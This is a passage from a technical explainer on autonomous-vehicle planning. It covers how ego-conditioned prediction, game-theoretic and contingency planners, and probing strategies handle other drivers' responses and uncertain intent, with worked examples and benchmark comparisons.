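A predictor can be accurate for merges that people made and still be wrong about a merge that the planner might make. Suppose half of all drivers are willing to make room. Human drivers can often tell which ones are willing, perhaps from a nod, and begin to merge in front of 80% of the willing drivers but only 10% of the unwilling ones. Recordings of 100 encounters would then contain 45 merges, 40 of them in front of willing drivers. A predictor trained on these recordings learns that 89% of drivers make room when someone merges. If the ego vehicle can't see nods, it will merge in front of willing and unwilling drivers alike, and only 50% will make room.

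In Judea Pearl's notation, *P*(yield | merge) is 89% but *P*(yield | do(merge)) is 50%. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that conditioning a forecast on an action does not by itself show how the world would respond to an action nobody took. Working out that response requires explicit assumptions about what causes what.

More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they would all be affected by the same selection. A predictor that had the same cues as the human drivers would do better, but recorded positions and speeds don't include cues such as a nod. Chen, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, write that the main thing missing is counterfactual traffic data. Such data would show what the same drivers would have done if the ego vehicle had acted differently, but it is not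 generally available. A test car that merged at random times could provide something close to it, though probably only on a closed track.

A complete plan can also reveal how other drivers reacted to it. If a recorded car finished merging after 4 s, the other driver must have slowed down earlier. A predictor that receives all 4 s at once can infer the slowdown from the completed merge, so it may forecast one for any plan that finishes in the gap. Feeding in the plan one step at a time avoids this, because the predicted drivers then respond only to what the ego vehicle has already done.

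### The ego vehicle as leader

The oldest of the three main approaches replaces the recordings with a theory of what the other driver wants. Suppose the merge has these values, in arbitrary points:

| | Driver holds speed | Driver slows |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle waits | ego −8, driver 0 | ego −8, driver −2 |
| Ego vehicle merges | ego −100, driver −100 | ego −1, driver −2 |

A predict-then-plan system forecasts that the driver will hold speed, compares −8 for waiting with −100 for merging, and waits. A leader–follower planner, which models the interaction as a Stackelberg game, first works out the driver's best reply to each plan. If the ego vehicle waits, the driver does best by holding speed, and the ego vehicle gets −8. If it merges, the driver does best by slowing, which gives the driver −2 instead of −100, and the ego vehicle gets −1. The planner therefore merges.

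Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, applied the idea to continuous steering and acceleration. In the notation of section 1, their planner looks for

*x*\* = argmax *R*ₑ(*x*, *y*\*(*x*)), where *y*\*(*x*) = argmax *R*ₕ(*x*, *y*)

Here *R*ₑ is the ego vehicle's reward, *R*ₕ is the human driver's, and argmax means the choice that gives the highest value. The researchers estimated *R*ₕ from examples of human driving using inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward under which the observed driving is close to optimal.

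Trying every plan would take too long, so the planner improves one plan in small steps. Each step requires the rate at which the driver's best reply changes as the plan changes. Suppose the ego vehicle moves over by an amount *e*, the driver brakes by an amount *h*, and the driver's reward is −*h*² − (*e* − *h*)². The best reply is *h* = *e*/2, so the driver brakes half a unit more for each extra unit the ego vehicle moves over. For more complicated rewards, calculus gives this rate without solving the driver's problem again for every small change. Sadigh (2017) reports in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, that this let the planner run in close to real time.

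The planner made the car merge in front of a driver to slow them down, block two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and back up slightly at an intersection so that the other car would go first. These moves came out of the optimisation; nobody had programmed them as signals.

The researchers then ran a user study in which people drove the other car, and the results suggested that the planner could bring about the intended changes. In an extended version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) also found that planning this way was more efficient than treating the other driver as a moving obstacle. These results support the claim that an automated vehicle can influence drivers on purpose, but they don't show that the influence lasts.

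The formula also assumes that the driver responds to the whole plan *x*. A real driver sees only the start of the plan and has to guess the rest. If the ego vehicle edges over to begin a merge, the driver may think it is drifting and wait to see what happens.

### Updating everyone's plan in turn

In the table, slowing is the driver's best reply to a merge, and merging is the ego vehicle's best reply to a driver who slows. Neither can do better by changing alone, so this pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. Another equilibrium is for the ego vehicle to wait and the driver to hold speed. Game theory alone does not determine which of the two will occur, but the leader–follower assumption selects the merge, which is the outcome the ego vehicle prefers.

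Sadigh's thesis gives two reasons for not solving for a Nash equilibrium. It is too hard to compute for continuous movements, and people tend not to follow such equilibria in everyday tasks. BIBeR, the planner that *Driving is a Game* introduced in December 2025, addresses the computing problem by choosing among fixed lists of paths:

1. A path generator called SPDM proposes 128 paths for the ego vehicle over the next 4 s. A neural network predicts five possible futures for each other vehicle, without regard to the ego vehicle's plan.
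2. BIBeR scores each ego path. It subtracts a penalty for every predicted future that the path collides with or comes too close to, and adds points for progress and comfort.
3. It multiplies the weight of each path by exp(score), so good paths gain weight and bad ones lose it.
4. It does the same for each other vehicle's futures, using the ego vehicle's new weights.
5. After ten rounds, the ego vehicle takes the path with the most weight.

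In a small example, the ego vehicle can merge or wait, and the driver is equally likely to hold speed or slow down. Merging scores 0.9 for progress but loses half of the 1.5-point collision penalty because it causes a collision only if the driver holds speed. Its total score is therefore 0.15, and its weight rises from 1 to about 1.16. Waiting scores 0 and keeps its weight of 1. BIBeR then updates the driver. Holding speed conflicts with the merge, so its weight drops to 0.42 and its probability falls from 50% to about 30%. After a second round, that probability is 8%, and merging has 68% of the ego vehicle's weight. The planner now treats slowing down as 92% likely, even though it has no new observations of the driver.

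It can do so partly because BIBeR counts progress and comfort only for the ego vehicle. Its calculation therefore applies no penalty when the other driver slows down, and only the original forecast weighs against that prediction. To compensate, BIBeR checks each driver's actual motion against both the original forecast and its own revised one. If the original fits better, BIBeR multiplies that driver's scores by a smaller confidence value before updating the weights. With a confidence of 0.2 for the driver in the example, the probability of holding speed falls only to 40% after two rounds. In simulation, this check improved the time to collision, which is how long the ego vehicle would take to hit something if nobody changed course.

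The order of the updates has a large effect. When BIBeR updated the ego vehicle first, the predicted drivers adapted to it. When BIBeR updated the ego vehicle last, it behaved more like a predict-then-plan system and its performance dropped significantly. The method therefore treats the vehicles less equally than the term "Nash equilibrium" suggests, because the ego vehicle still leads.

The fairest comparison is with SPDM alone, which chooses among its own paths using constant-speed forecasts. In 30 difficult lane changes among simulated drivers trained on real traffic, BIBeR scored 70.0 out of 100 and SPDM 63.4. BIBeR gained its advantage by keeping safer margins rather than forcing its way in. It kept a safe time to collision in 26 of the 30, compared with 20 for SPDM, but made slightly less progress. On two sets of more ordinary scenarios, it scored 1 and 3 points lower than SPDM.

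### Learned responses and INTERACT

Both of these methods need a formula for what other drivers want. Learned conditional prediction instead uses a model trained on recorded traffic to predict how they will respond. In *HYPE* (Yu, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), a planner from Mercedes-Benz, a neural network predicts which parts of the road others will occupy for each of three proposed paths for the car. Monte Carlo tree search then adjusts each path, with a penalty for straying from the proposal. In 200 simulated scenarios with reactive traffic, HYPE had a collision rate of 0.5%, compared with 1.5% for PDM-Closed, the simple sequential planner from section 1, and 2.5% for DTPP, an earlier planner that also conditions its predictions on the car's own plan.

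The main difficulty is computing time, because the planner has to query the network again for every plan it wants a forecast for. INTERACT, which Distelzweig and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Freiburg published in September 2026, queries it only once for each manoeuvre:

1. **Build candidate manoeuvres.** The software draws smooth curves from the car's position to points on its own lane and the neighbouring lanes. A nearer point gives a quicker lane change. It combines each curve with five target speeds, makes sure that a car could physically drive the result, and scores it. It keeps the best candidate and then adds the ones that differ most from those already chosen, until it has five. These are the "anchors".
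2. **Predict the response to each anchor.** A traffic model called SMART generates everyone's motion in steps of half a second. After each step, INTERACT overwrites the ego vehicle's predicted move with the next piece of the anchor, and the other vehicles respond to that in the following step.
3. **Refine each anchor.** The software makes 24 random variations of the anchor's steering and acceleration, keeps the best six, and draws the next 24 from around those. It does this ten times for each anchor, always against the forecast from step 2.
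4. **Choose.** The ego vehicle follows the refined plan with the highest score.

This makes 1,200 variations at each planning step, with only five forecasts. To keep a forecast valid for the variations around its anchor, step 3 maximises

*J* = *S* − 0.1 × *d*

where *S* scores safety, progress and comfort, and *d* is the average distance in metres between the variation and its anchor. Straying by 2 m on average therefore costs 0.2. INTERACT drops this penalty when the anchor itself leads to a predicted collision. That lets the plan get away from the collision, but it also allows the plan to move furthest from the anchor just when the situation is dangerous.

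Step 2 is closer to Pearl's "do" than to exact conditioning on the anchor, which is how Distelzweig and colleagues describe it. Exact conditioning would favour responses that make the ego vehicle's later moves look natural, such as an early slowdown by the driver behind. Step 2 instead overwrites the ego vehicle's moves one at a time, so later moves do not influence the prediction of earlier responses. This does not solve the problem of the nod, because SMART learned how drivers respond from recordings of people who chose when to merge.

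INTERACT also uses only one sampled response per anchor. If 70% of drivers would open the gap, the sample will usually show it opening, and the refined plan will depend on the gap opening.

The researchers tested INTERACT in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives, and in interPlan, a collection of harder hand-made scenarios for the same simulator. These are the scores out of 100 with simulated drivers who react to the ego vehicle:

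| Planner | Ordinary (1,118 scenarios) | Hard nuPlan set | interPlan (80) | interPlan lane changes (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 75.2 | 41.9 | 61.6 |
| DTPP | 66.1 | 63.7 | 30.3 | 67.9 |
| HYPE | 92.6 | – | – | – |
| BIBeR | 89.8 | 79.6 | 55.6 | 81.2 |
| BIBeR, filtered | 92.8 | 83.0 | 60.1 | 84.5 |
| TerraZero | 94.2 | – | 70.9 | – |
| INTERACT | 93.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 | 89.1 |

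The filtered version of BIBeR first discards paths that look unsafe under constant-speed forecasts. TerraZero was trained by driving against copies of itself and makes no separate forecast.

INTERACT did best on lane changes and on the hard nuPlan set. It also scored 94.7 on 200 scenarios with moving traffic, where PDM-Closed scored 91.5. On the complete interPlan collection of 335 scenarios, it scored 79.1 and TerraZero scored 71.3. INTERACT did less well on the usual selection of 80 scenarios, where it came third in a table that omits SPDM, which scored 64 in the earlier tests described in section 1. SPDM, a good predict-then-plan system, also scored 84.1 on the lane changes, so INTERACT led it by only 5 points there, compared with 27 over PDM-Closed.

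Distelzweig and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of INTERACT one at a time. The table gives the change in score:

| Change | Hard nuPlan set | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| No anchors | −13.4 | −12.2 |
| No refinement | −2.9 | −5.0 |
| Standard score instead of a continuous one | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| Learned forecast that ignores the ego plan | +0.1 | −4.4 |
| Constant-speed forecast | −1.2 | −3.8 |

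The anchors mattered most, which fits the earlier finding that a planner's candidate paths often limit it more than its forecasts do. Using five anchors instead of one helped a great deal, but adding more led to extra collisions on the hard set. The continuous score helps the search because it grades collisions by how far the vehicles overlap. The standard score treats all collisions as equally bad, so it can't guide the search toward less severe ones.

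Ego-conditioning made no real difference on the hard set. On the lane changes, it added 4.4 points, because the ego vehicle made more progress. There were no at-fault collisions with or without it. With only 30 lane changes, this is modest evidence, but the benefit appeared, as the theory predicts, in the scenarios that depend on others making room.

INTERACT is not yet fast enough to replan ten times a second. When it processes the anchors in parallel, it needs about 33 ms to build them, 172 ms for a ten-step forecast and 32 ms for refinement, a total of about 237 ms.

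### Do drivers respond to the manoeuvre or to its details?

INTERACT's five forecasts are enough only if other drivers respond mainly to the intent behind the car's path. Distelzweig and colleagues assume this but did not test it with people.

The simulated drivers in the benchmark do respond to the details of the ego vehicle's path, so two paths with the same intent to merge can cause very different braking. The drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and the one in the merging example has a desired gap of 6 m and a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s². If the ego vehicle merges at the driver's speed and leaves a 5 m gap, the driver brakes gently, at about 0.7 m/s². If it leaves 3 m at the same speed, the driver brakes at about 4.5 m/s², which many people would consider close to an emergency stop.

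Without the penalty on distance from the anchor, the plans made more progress, but the share of runs with a safe time to collision fell by more than 6 points on both the hard set and the lane changes. This also suggests that more than the intent matters, although some of the plans that strayed from the anchor may have turned into a different manoeuvre. A penalty five times as large reduced progress without making the plans any safer, so small departures from the anchor seem acceptable.

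Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence from people in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*. They used a driving simulator to study how people accelerate around an automated vehicle, and found that a linear formula based on the state of both vehicles could describe this acceleration. People also responded differently depending on whether the automated vehicle yielded, refused to yield or adapted to them. Their responses therefore depend on both the broad manoeuvre and the exact state of the two vehicles from moment to moment.

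The premise is best treated as an approximation that holds near each anchor, and over a shorter distance in tight gaps. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest adjusting the permitted distance to how sensitive the predicted drivers are to changes in the plan. A planner could also forecast the response to its final plan before executing it, which would take roughly another 170 ms.

### Counting on others to brake

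A planner that predicts others will brake to avoid a crash may come to rely on their braking. Mustafa and colleagues explain that ego-conditioned prediction makes the ego vehicle the leader. Planning then implicitly assumes that everyone else will adapt, and the vehicle may drive too aggressively, as happened in their on-ramp tests. A summary of Sadigh's work in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes the resulting actions as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer, so some assertiveness is intended.

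The objection is that a planner may impose on drivers who brake for it and may hit drivers who don't. Penalising other drivers' braking mainly addresses the first problem. Interactive Joint Planning, from Chen's team at NVIDIA, uses such a penalty. It starts from an ordinary forecast, then plans paths for the ego vehicle and up to six nearby road users together, using the others' planned paths as its forecast of how they will respond.

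The planner could easily act as if it controlled other people, so Chen and colleagues added a penalty for others' acceleration and jerk, which is a form of joint objective. If the penalty grows with the square of acceleration, making a driver lose 1 m/s by braking at 1 m/s² for one second adds 1 point. Losing the same speed by braking at 4 m/s² for a quarter of a second adds 4. The penalty therefore favors early, gentle merges.

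A further penalty for moving other road users away from their forecast paths limits how much influence the planner can assume. BIBeR's confidence check has a similar purpose but adjusts the limit to how each driver has behaved so far, whereas Chen and colleagues set their weights by hand.

In 50 simulated scenes, Interactive Joint Planning scored 0.95 out of 1 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 0.66 for a version that planned around fixed forecasts. The fixed-forecast version scored higher on progress, at 0.95 compared with 0.86. These results are the opposite of what the objection implies. Chen and colleagues suspect that the fixed forecasts sometimes left no feasible path and that the planner then overreacted. They attribute the few collisions under Interactive Joint Planning to other vehicles that failed to yield. Those vehicles may have been at fault, but a planner that expects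 others to adapt is especially vulnerable to drivers who don't.

Politeness terms can also have odd results. In *How Shall I Drive?*, Ren, Elliott and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars at an intersection and penalised the automated one for departing from what it inferred the other driver wanted it to do. With a large penalty, the car followed the other driver's wishes, but with a small one it learned what the researchers call "passive-aggressive" motions, which gently force the other driver to yield.

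### Drivers who know the car will yield

A planner that never relies on others to make room has the opposite problem, because people may learn to take advantage of it. In the merging table, the leader–follower argument works because a driver who holds speed against a merge gets −100. But a safe automated vehicle would back out, and the driver would then get 0. A driver who is certain of this does better by holding speed than by slowing, so the merge fails.

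If the driver thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the other car won't back out in time, slowing is better, because 2% of −100 is −2. Human drivers benefit from this doubt whenever they edge into a line of traffic, but an automated vehicle with a reputation for always stopping does not, however well it predicts how others will respond to its plan.

A cautious car can be held up by other drivers even if it has no reputation for caution. Ren and colleagues describe an incident, reported by Waymo, in which one of the company's cars got stuck at an intersection because drivers on the other road never came to a complete stop, and the car took this to mean that they wanted to go first. These drivers may well have treated everyone that way, so the incident is not clear evidence that they deliberately exploited the car.

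Experiments show that people adapt to cars that push in. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had 20 people drive a simulated car alongside an automated one and 11 people interact with a drone, over more than 25 encounters. Existing methods for influencing people worked in the first few encounters, but participants then learned to avoid or ignore the robot. In traffic, a driver might speed up to pass the automated vehicle or keep it from merging.

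The older methods, including Sadigh's, assume that a person always responds to the same move in the same way. Sagheb and colleagues instead treat the person's strategy as a hidden state that changes with what the robot does. Their planner can account for the fact that a merge may succeed now but make the driver less willing to give way later. In their studies, the planner kept its influence over people more effectively than the older methods did.

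An automated vehicle seldom meets the same driver 25 times on the road. Local drivers can still learn what to expect from a fleet running the same software, because an encounter with one car shows them how the others will behave. Sagheb and colleagues warn that a car that always yields may encourage people to drive aggressively around it, but their experiments provide more direct evidence for the loss of influence than for this effect.

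A car that sometimes yields, depending on what the other driver does, should be harder to exploit. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes such a car, which responds at intersections based on data about how people drive when it is unclear who should go first. In a virtual-reality simulator, drivers had a better experience with this car than with cars that always or never yielded. But if drivers respond differently to each kind of car, as Broaddus and colleagues found, changing how an automated car yields will also change how people respond to it, and a predictor trained on responses to the old behaviour would need new data.

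## Acting while the other driver's intent is still uncertain

Even a good ego-conditioned prediction gives only probabilities. If the predicted chance that a driver will yield is 90%, the planner still has to choose a move before it is clear whether the driver will. It can handle this uncertainty in four main ways. It can act on the most likely intent as though it were certain, or choose the single plan with the lowest average cost over all intents. It can keep a contingency plan, which has one shared opening and a separate continuation for each possible intent. Or it can probe, which means choosing a move partly because the other driver's response will reveal their intent or traits.

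### One merge, four answers

In an example merge, the other driver yields with probability 0.9. In arbitrary units, the penalty for merging now is 0 if the driver yields and 100 if they don't. The penalty for waiting for a later gap is 5. The ego vehicle can also spend one second in a position where it can still merge or wait, for a penalty of 1.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
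| Go now | 0.1 × 100 | 10 |
| Wait | 5 | 5 |
| Keep both options open, and the second reveals the intent | 1 + 0.1 × 5 | 1.5 |
| Keep both options open, and the second reveals nothing | 1 + 5 | 6 |

A planner that acts on the most likely intent goes immediately, because it assumes the other driver will yield and calculates a penalty of zero. The actual average penalty is 10, the highest in the table. A planner that averages over intents waits, which is safe but wastes time with the nine in ten drivers who would have made room. A contingency plan does best if the extra second reveals the other driver's intent, and this holds for any estimated probability of yielding between about 20% and 99%. If the second reveals nothing, the ego vehicle incurs a penalty of 1 with no benefit and then waits anyway.

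Real evidence usually falls between these extremes. Suppose 80% of drivers who intend to yield slow down during that second, as do 20% of those who don't. The ego vehicle goes if the other driver slows, and otherwise it waits. In 2% of encounters, it goes in front of a driver who slowed without meaning to yield, which adds 2 to the average cost. In 26%, it waits, which adds 1.3. The second itself adds 1, so the total is 4.3, only a little better than waiting from the start.

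Probing is meant to make the second more informative. If the ego vehicle edges towards the gap, perhaps 95% of yielding drivers slow down and only 5% of drivers who won't yield do. Even if this raises the cost of that second from 1 to 1.5, the total cost drops to 2.7.

### Contingency games

Many contingency planners branch around fixed forecasts, so they ignore the ego vehicle's influence just as predict-then-plan does. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, combined contingency planning with game theory. In their main example, a car approaches a pedestrian in the middle of the road who may be heading for either side. The planner sets up a separate game for each intent *θ*, in which the car and the pedestrian respond to each other. It then links the games by making the car do the same thing in all of them at first:

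minimise Σ *b*(*θ*) *C*(*x*_θ, *y*_θ), with every *x*_θ identical until time *t*_b

Here *b*(*θ*) is the belief, *x*_θ is the car's plan if the intent is *θ*, and *y*_θ is what a pedestrian with that intent would do in response. The branching time *t*_b is when the planner expects to know the intent. Each *x*_θ must also avoid a pedestrian who follows *y*_θ, so the part the plans share before *t*_b has to leave a safe continuation even for an unlikely intent.

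Acting on the most likely intent and averaging over intents are the two extremes of this formula. If the plans for each intent may differ from the first step, the planner has to commit to one of them. If they may never differ, a single plan has to be safe for both intents over the whole five seconds, so the pedestrian blocks both sides of the road and the car brakes hard. Planning as if the car will never learn anything more is another source of the frozen robot problem. With a branching time in between, the car only needs to ease off, because the pedestrian will have cleared its path one way or the other by the time it arrives.

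The planner estimates the branching time by treating its latest prediction for each intent as if it were observed. It counts how many steps the belief would take to become nearly certain in each case, and uses the largest count. The branching time is therefore late when two intents begin with similar movements.

Peters and colleagues simulated the pedestrian scenario and a highway overtaking scenario, with 70 starting positions in each. The planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, which all failed in under 1% of runs. In some of these failures, early observations favoured the wrong intent and the car committed to it. The contingency planner also drove more efficiently than one that never branched. Much of this advantage came from estimating the branching time well. A version that always assumed the intent would become certain one step ahead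 did worse, and an idealised version that was given the true branching time did better.

The simulated people chose their movements by solving the same kind of game as the planner, so the test conditions favoured the method. The method also assumes that uncertainty disappears completely at the branching time. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025), which uses contingency games as the lower level of a larger planner, keeps this assumption. In the merge above, a planner that assumed full certainty after one second would calculate the cost of keeping its options open as 1.5, but the actual cost with the 80% and 20% evidence is 4.3.

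*CoPlanner* uses a neural network instead of a game. It generates a short joint opening movement for all the vehicles, then several ways the scene could continue. Its candidate paths for the ego vehicle share that opening, and it picks the path with the best average score over the continuations. This is closer to averaging than to a full contingency plan, because it produces one path rather than one for each intent. The ego vehicle can still change course when it replans.

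### Intents that become clear at different times

A single branching time works badly when there are several people to watch. If a cyclist's intent will be clear in one second and a pedestrian's in three, branching after one second means guessing what the pedestrian will do, while waiting until three means ignoring for two seconds what the cyclist has already shown.

*Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, September 2026) replaces the single branching time with a tree. Two people with two possible intents each give four combinations, with one plan for each. All four plans are identical until the first person's intent is clear. They then split into two pairs, and the plans in each pair stay identical until the second person's intent is clear. The second branching time may depend on which intent the first person turned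 out to have.

Solving all the combinations as one problem is slow, so the software solves a separate game for each combination in parallel. It then averages the parts of the plans that should be identical, giving more weight to more likely combinations, and penalises each plan for departing from the average. It repeats this a limited number of times, eight in the main experiment.

In that experiment, a robot had to pass two people crossing its path, the second of whom started moving later. Lechardoy and colleagues ran 100 variations with each method. The tree succeeded in 94 and the single branching time in 66. Both methods succeeded in 62 variations, only the tree in 32, and only the single branching time in 4. In the 62 variations where both succeeded, the tree also reduced the average cost by 15% and abrupt control changes by 26%.

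The remaining failures mostly happened when the two people were close together and the second moved late, which left the robot little time to adapt. Sometimes the robot stopped because its earlier moves had left it no way past the second person. In other cases the solver reached its iteration limit before the plans agreed, and the robot violated the safety distance. More computation might prevent the second kind of failure, but the method is already too slow. It took 0.46 s on average to plan each step, which represented only 0.2 s of driving. The version with a single branching time took 1.72 s. In a demonstration with four cars whose intent was uncertain, giving 16 combinations, the older method failed to finish. With the newer method the ego vehicle overtook safely, at a median of 2.14 s per step.

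The planner must also decide in advance the order in which people will reveal their intents. This is easy when one person is much closer than the other, but harder at a junction where everyone is waiting for someone else to move.

### How much is it worth to plan with uncertainty?

A contingency game simplifies how the belief will change. A POMDP planner can instead simulate the belief changing after every observation, but this takes much more computation. Sunberg and Kochenderfer measured the benefit of this extra computation in a difficult freeway manoeuvre. The ego vehicle starts in the rightmost of four lanes and must make three lane changes within 1,000 m, with up to ten other vehicles nearby.

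The other drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, with traits between timid and aggressive. A timid driver wants to travel at 27.8 m/s with a time gap of 2 s, and an aggressive one at 38.9 m/s with a gap of 1 s. Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared five planners with one that knew every driver's true traits. All six used Monte Carlo tree search, so they differed mainly in what they assumed about those traits:

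| Planner | Assumption about traits | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | every driver is average | often reaches the lane, but with many unsafe events |
| Naive | traits are random at every step, so watching a driver teaches nothing | safe, but reaches the lane in at most 80% of runs |
| Mean state | each driver has the average traits in the current belief | usually better than the first two, but still overconfident |
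| QMDP | traits are uncertain now but known after one step | better than mean state |
| POMCPOW | traits stay uncertain, and observations gradually narrow them down | as good as QMDP or better |
| All-knowing | the true traits | the upper limit |

The last three of the five planners update their beliefs with a particle filter. QMDP averages over traits but assumes that the uncertainty will vanish after its next move. In the worked merge, it would assign the extra second a penalty of 1.5 no matter what that second revealed. It would never accept an extra penalty of 0.5 to edge over, because it assumes the intent will become clear anyway. If watching revealed nothing, it could go on hesitating, with a penalty of 1 each second. POMCPOW (partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening) simulates what the ego vehicle would see after each action and how it would then respond.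 It can therefore keep contingency plans and, where worthwhile, choose actions that help reveal the other driver's intent.

Each planner ran with five weights on safety, from 0.5 to 8, and each combination of planner, weight and driver population was simulated 5,000 times. This produced a curve for each planner showing the trade-off between safety and success. POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe events or raised the success rate by 50% compared with the normal-behaviour and naive planners.

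A run counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or dropped below 15 m/s. The simulator made crashes impossible, partly by removing any action that would cause one, as a separate safety layer might do in a real car. The study therefore shows how often a planner disrupted the traffic around it, but provides little evidence about collision rates.

Putting more weight on safety sometimes made unsafe runs more common. This happened at one point as the weight increased, for the mean-state planner in one population and the normal-behaviour planner in another. Sunberg and Kochenderfer suggest that the more cautious plans kept the car on the road longer, leaving more time for events that its poor driver model could not predict. The rate of hard braking per kilometre still fell.

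### Why it matters whether traits go together

The benefit of the more sophisticated planners depended on how closely one driver trait predicted another. For example, a driver who clearly wants to travel at about 36 m/s is three-quarters of the way from timid to aggressive in preferred speed. If all traits are perfectly correlated, the planner can infer that this driver wants a time gap of 1.25 s and has a politeness of 0.25. If the traits are unrelated, the preferred gap could still be anywhere from 1 s to 2 s, or 30 m to 60 m at 30 m/s.

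With perfectly correlated traits, the mean-state planner, QMDP and POMCPOW all came close to the all-knowing planner, because a few observations were enough to infer the traits, leaving little uncertainty to plan for. With unrelated traits, QMDP clearly beat the mean-state planner and POMCPOW clearly beat QMDP, but all three remained well short of the all-knowing planner. A correlation of 0.75 gave results in between. Sunberg and colleagues had also found that estimating traits helped most when they were correlated, in an earlier version that scored planners on how quickly they reached the lane and had no distance limit.

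Whether a carmaker should use the more complex planning therefore depends on how well easily measured behaviour, such as speed, predicts drivers' responses to a merge. If it predicts them well, a simple planner with a good estimate of the driver's intent may be enough. The simulations cannot settle this, because the researchers set the correlation themselves.

Two further tests gave the planners incorrect assumptions about the drivers. In the first, planners that assumed drivers' traits were either uncorrelated or perfectly correlated drove among populations with every degree of correlation. Performance did not drop drastically, although assuming correlation helped when the traits were perfectly correlated. In the second, the range of drivers' traits varied from a fifth to twice the width the planner assumed. At double width, preferred time gaps ran from 0.5 s to 2.5 s. The planners lost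 little when drivers varied less than assumed, but did much worse when drivers varied more. It is therefore safer to start with a belief that is too broad than one that is too narrow.

Both tests changed the driver model's parameter values but kept its formulas. A real driver who changes their mind or misreads the ego vehicle would be a harder test. Sunberg and Kochenderfer name the driver model as the study's main weakness.

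They also explain why POMCPOW beat QMDP only in some cases. The ego vehicle could reach its lane without sacrificing performance to learn about other drivers. Actions taken to learn about them should matter more where ordinary driving reveals little.

### Moves that make drivers reveal themselves

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave their planner a bonus, on top of its usual reward, for any expected drop in the entropy of its belief. In the worked merge, the 90% belief has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Watching the driver for a second reduces this to an average of 0.36 bits, and edging over reduces it to 0.17, so the bonus favours edging over.

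The hidden trait in their experiments was whether a driver was paying attention. They modelled a distracted driver as someone who gives less weight to avoiding collisions. This predicts a weaker reaction, but it treats inattention as a preference. The planner then looked for moves to which attentive and distracted drivers would respond very differently. It found three:

- nudging into the driver's lane on a highway
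- braking in front of the driver
- inching into an intersection

Eight people then drove against the planner in a simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Probing identified their state more accurately than passive observation, which sometimes got it wrong. When the driver was distracted, the automated car returned to its lane, braked less, or reversed out of the intersection. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, the longer 2018 account of this work, reports that probing also improved efficiency.

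An information bonus can reward the ego vehicle for learning things it doesn't need. If it will wait regardless, finding out whether the other driver would have yielded has no practical value, but the bonus still rewards it. Designers have to choose a weight for the bonus that encourages useful probes but not idle ones. Sadigh and colleagues set it by experiment and describe the balance as an open problem.

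In August 2026, Mustafa and colleagues published a planner that uses model predictive path integral control, which samples many random variations of a plan and averages them, giving far more weight to those with low cost. The planner groups similar variations, and for each group a neural network generates several possible responses by the other drivers. The planner updates the probability of each response at every step of the forecast. If an assertive plan leads another driver to yield clearly, the probability concentrates on that response. This lowers the estimated risk of collision and makes the plan more attractive without a separate bonus.

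To isolate this effect, the researchers also tested a passive version that kept the probabilities fixed throughout the forecast. It was one of the three simpler ego-conditioned planners in the tests described in section 1, and the active version beat it in both the lane merge and the on-ramp merge. The largest difference came in left turns across oncoming traffic:

| Planner in left turns | Collisions | Deadlocks |
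|---|---|---|
| Active | 0% | 5% |
| Passive | 10% | 30% |
| Predict-then-plan | 5% | 15% |

In 20 runs each, the active planner got stuck once and the passive one six times, which is suggestive but not conclusive. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from learning about the other driver. Each variation is a single sequence of controls with no separate branch for a driver who refuses, so the calculation includes little of the direct benefit of being able to choose better later. Assertive plans probably rate well in large part because they influence the driver. The ego vehicle also learns from the driver's response and can use that information when it replans.

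### A safety margin that depends on what the car knows

A probing planner has to decide when to stop probing, and how much room to leave in the meantime. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, tied both decisions to one number in November 2026. Their controller represents the other driver's character, from cooperative to aggressive, as a single hidden trait. It keeps an estimate of the trait and the variance *P* of that estimate. It then defines "clarity" as

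*β* = 1 / (1 + *P*)

Clarity approaches 0 when the controller knows almost nothing about the driver and reaches 1 when it is certain. The safety margin it requires is

*h* = *h*_safe + *κ*(1/*β* − 1)

where *h*_safe is the margin for a driver whose character is known and *κ* sets how much extra room uncertainty calls for. Since 1/*β* − 1 is just *P*, the extra room is proportional to the variance.

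The controller compares this margin with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst 5% of predicted clearances. For example, if a plan's predicted clearances have a mean of 5 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, its CVaR is about 2.9 m. With *h*_safe = 1 m and *κ* = 2 m, the margin is 3 m at a clarity of 0.5, so the plan fails. At a clarity of 0.84, the margin is about 1.4 m, and the plan passes. The controller penalizes a plan that fails, but can still choose it if every alternative is worse.

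The controller's objective also penalizes low clarity, which encourages it to probe. This incentive fades on its own, so no stopping rule is needed. Starting from a variance of 1, halving the variance three times raises clarity from 0.50 to 0.67, then 0.80, then 0.89. Because each gain is smaller than the last, further probing eventually isn't worth a delay. Wang and colleagues prove that, apart from solver error, the extra cost the controller accepts for information is at most a fixed weight times 1 − *β*. The proof assumes that the other driver's character stays the same during the encounter.

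They compared the controller with four others, all of which they reimplemented for the same simulator:

- RA-MPPI limits the worst-case risk but does not estimate the driver's character.
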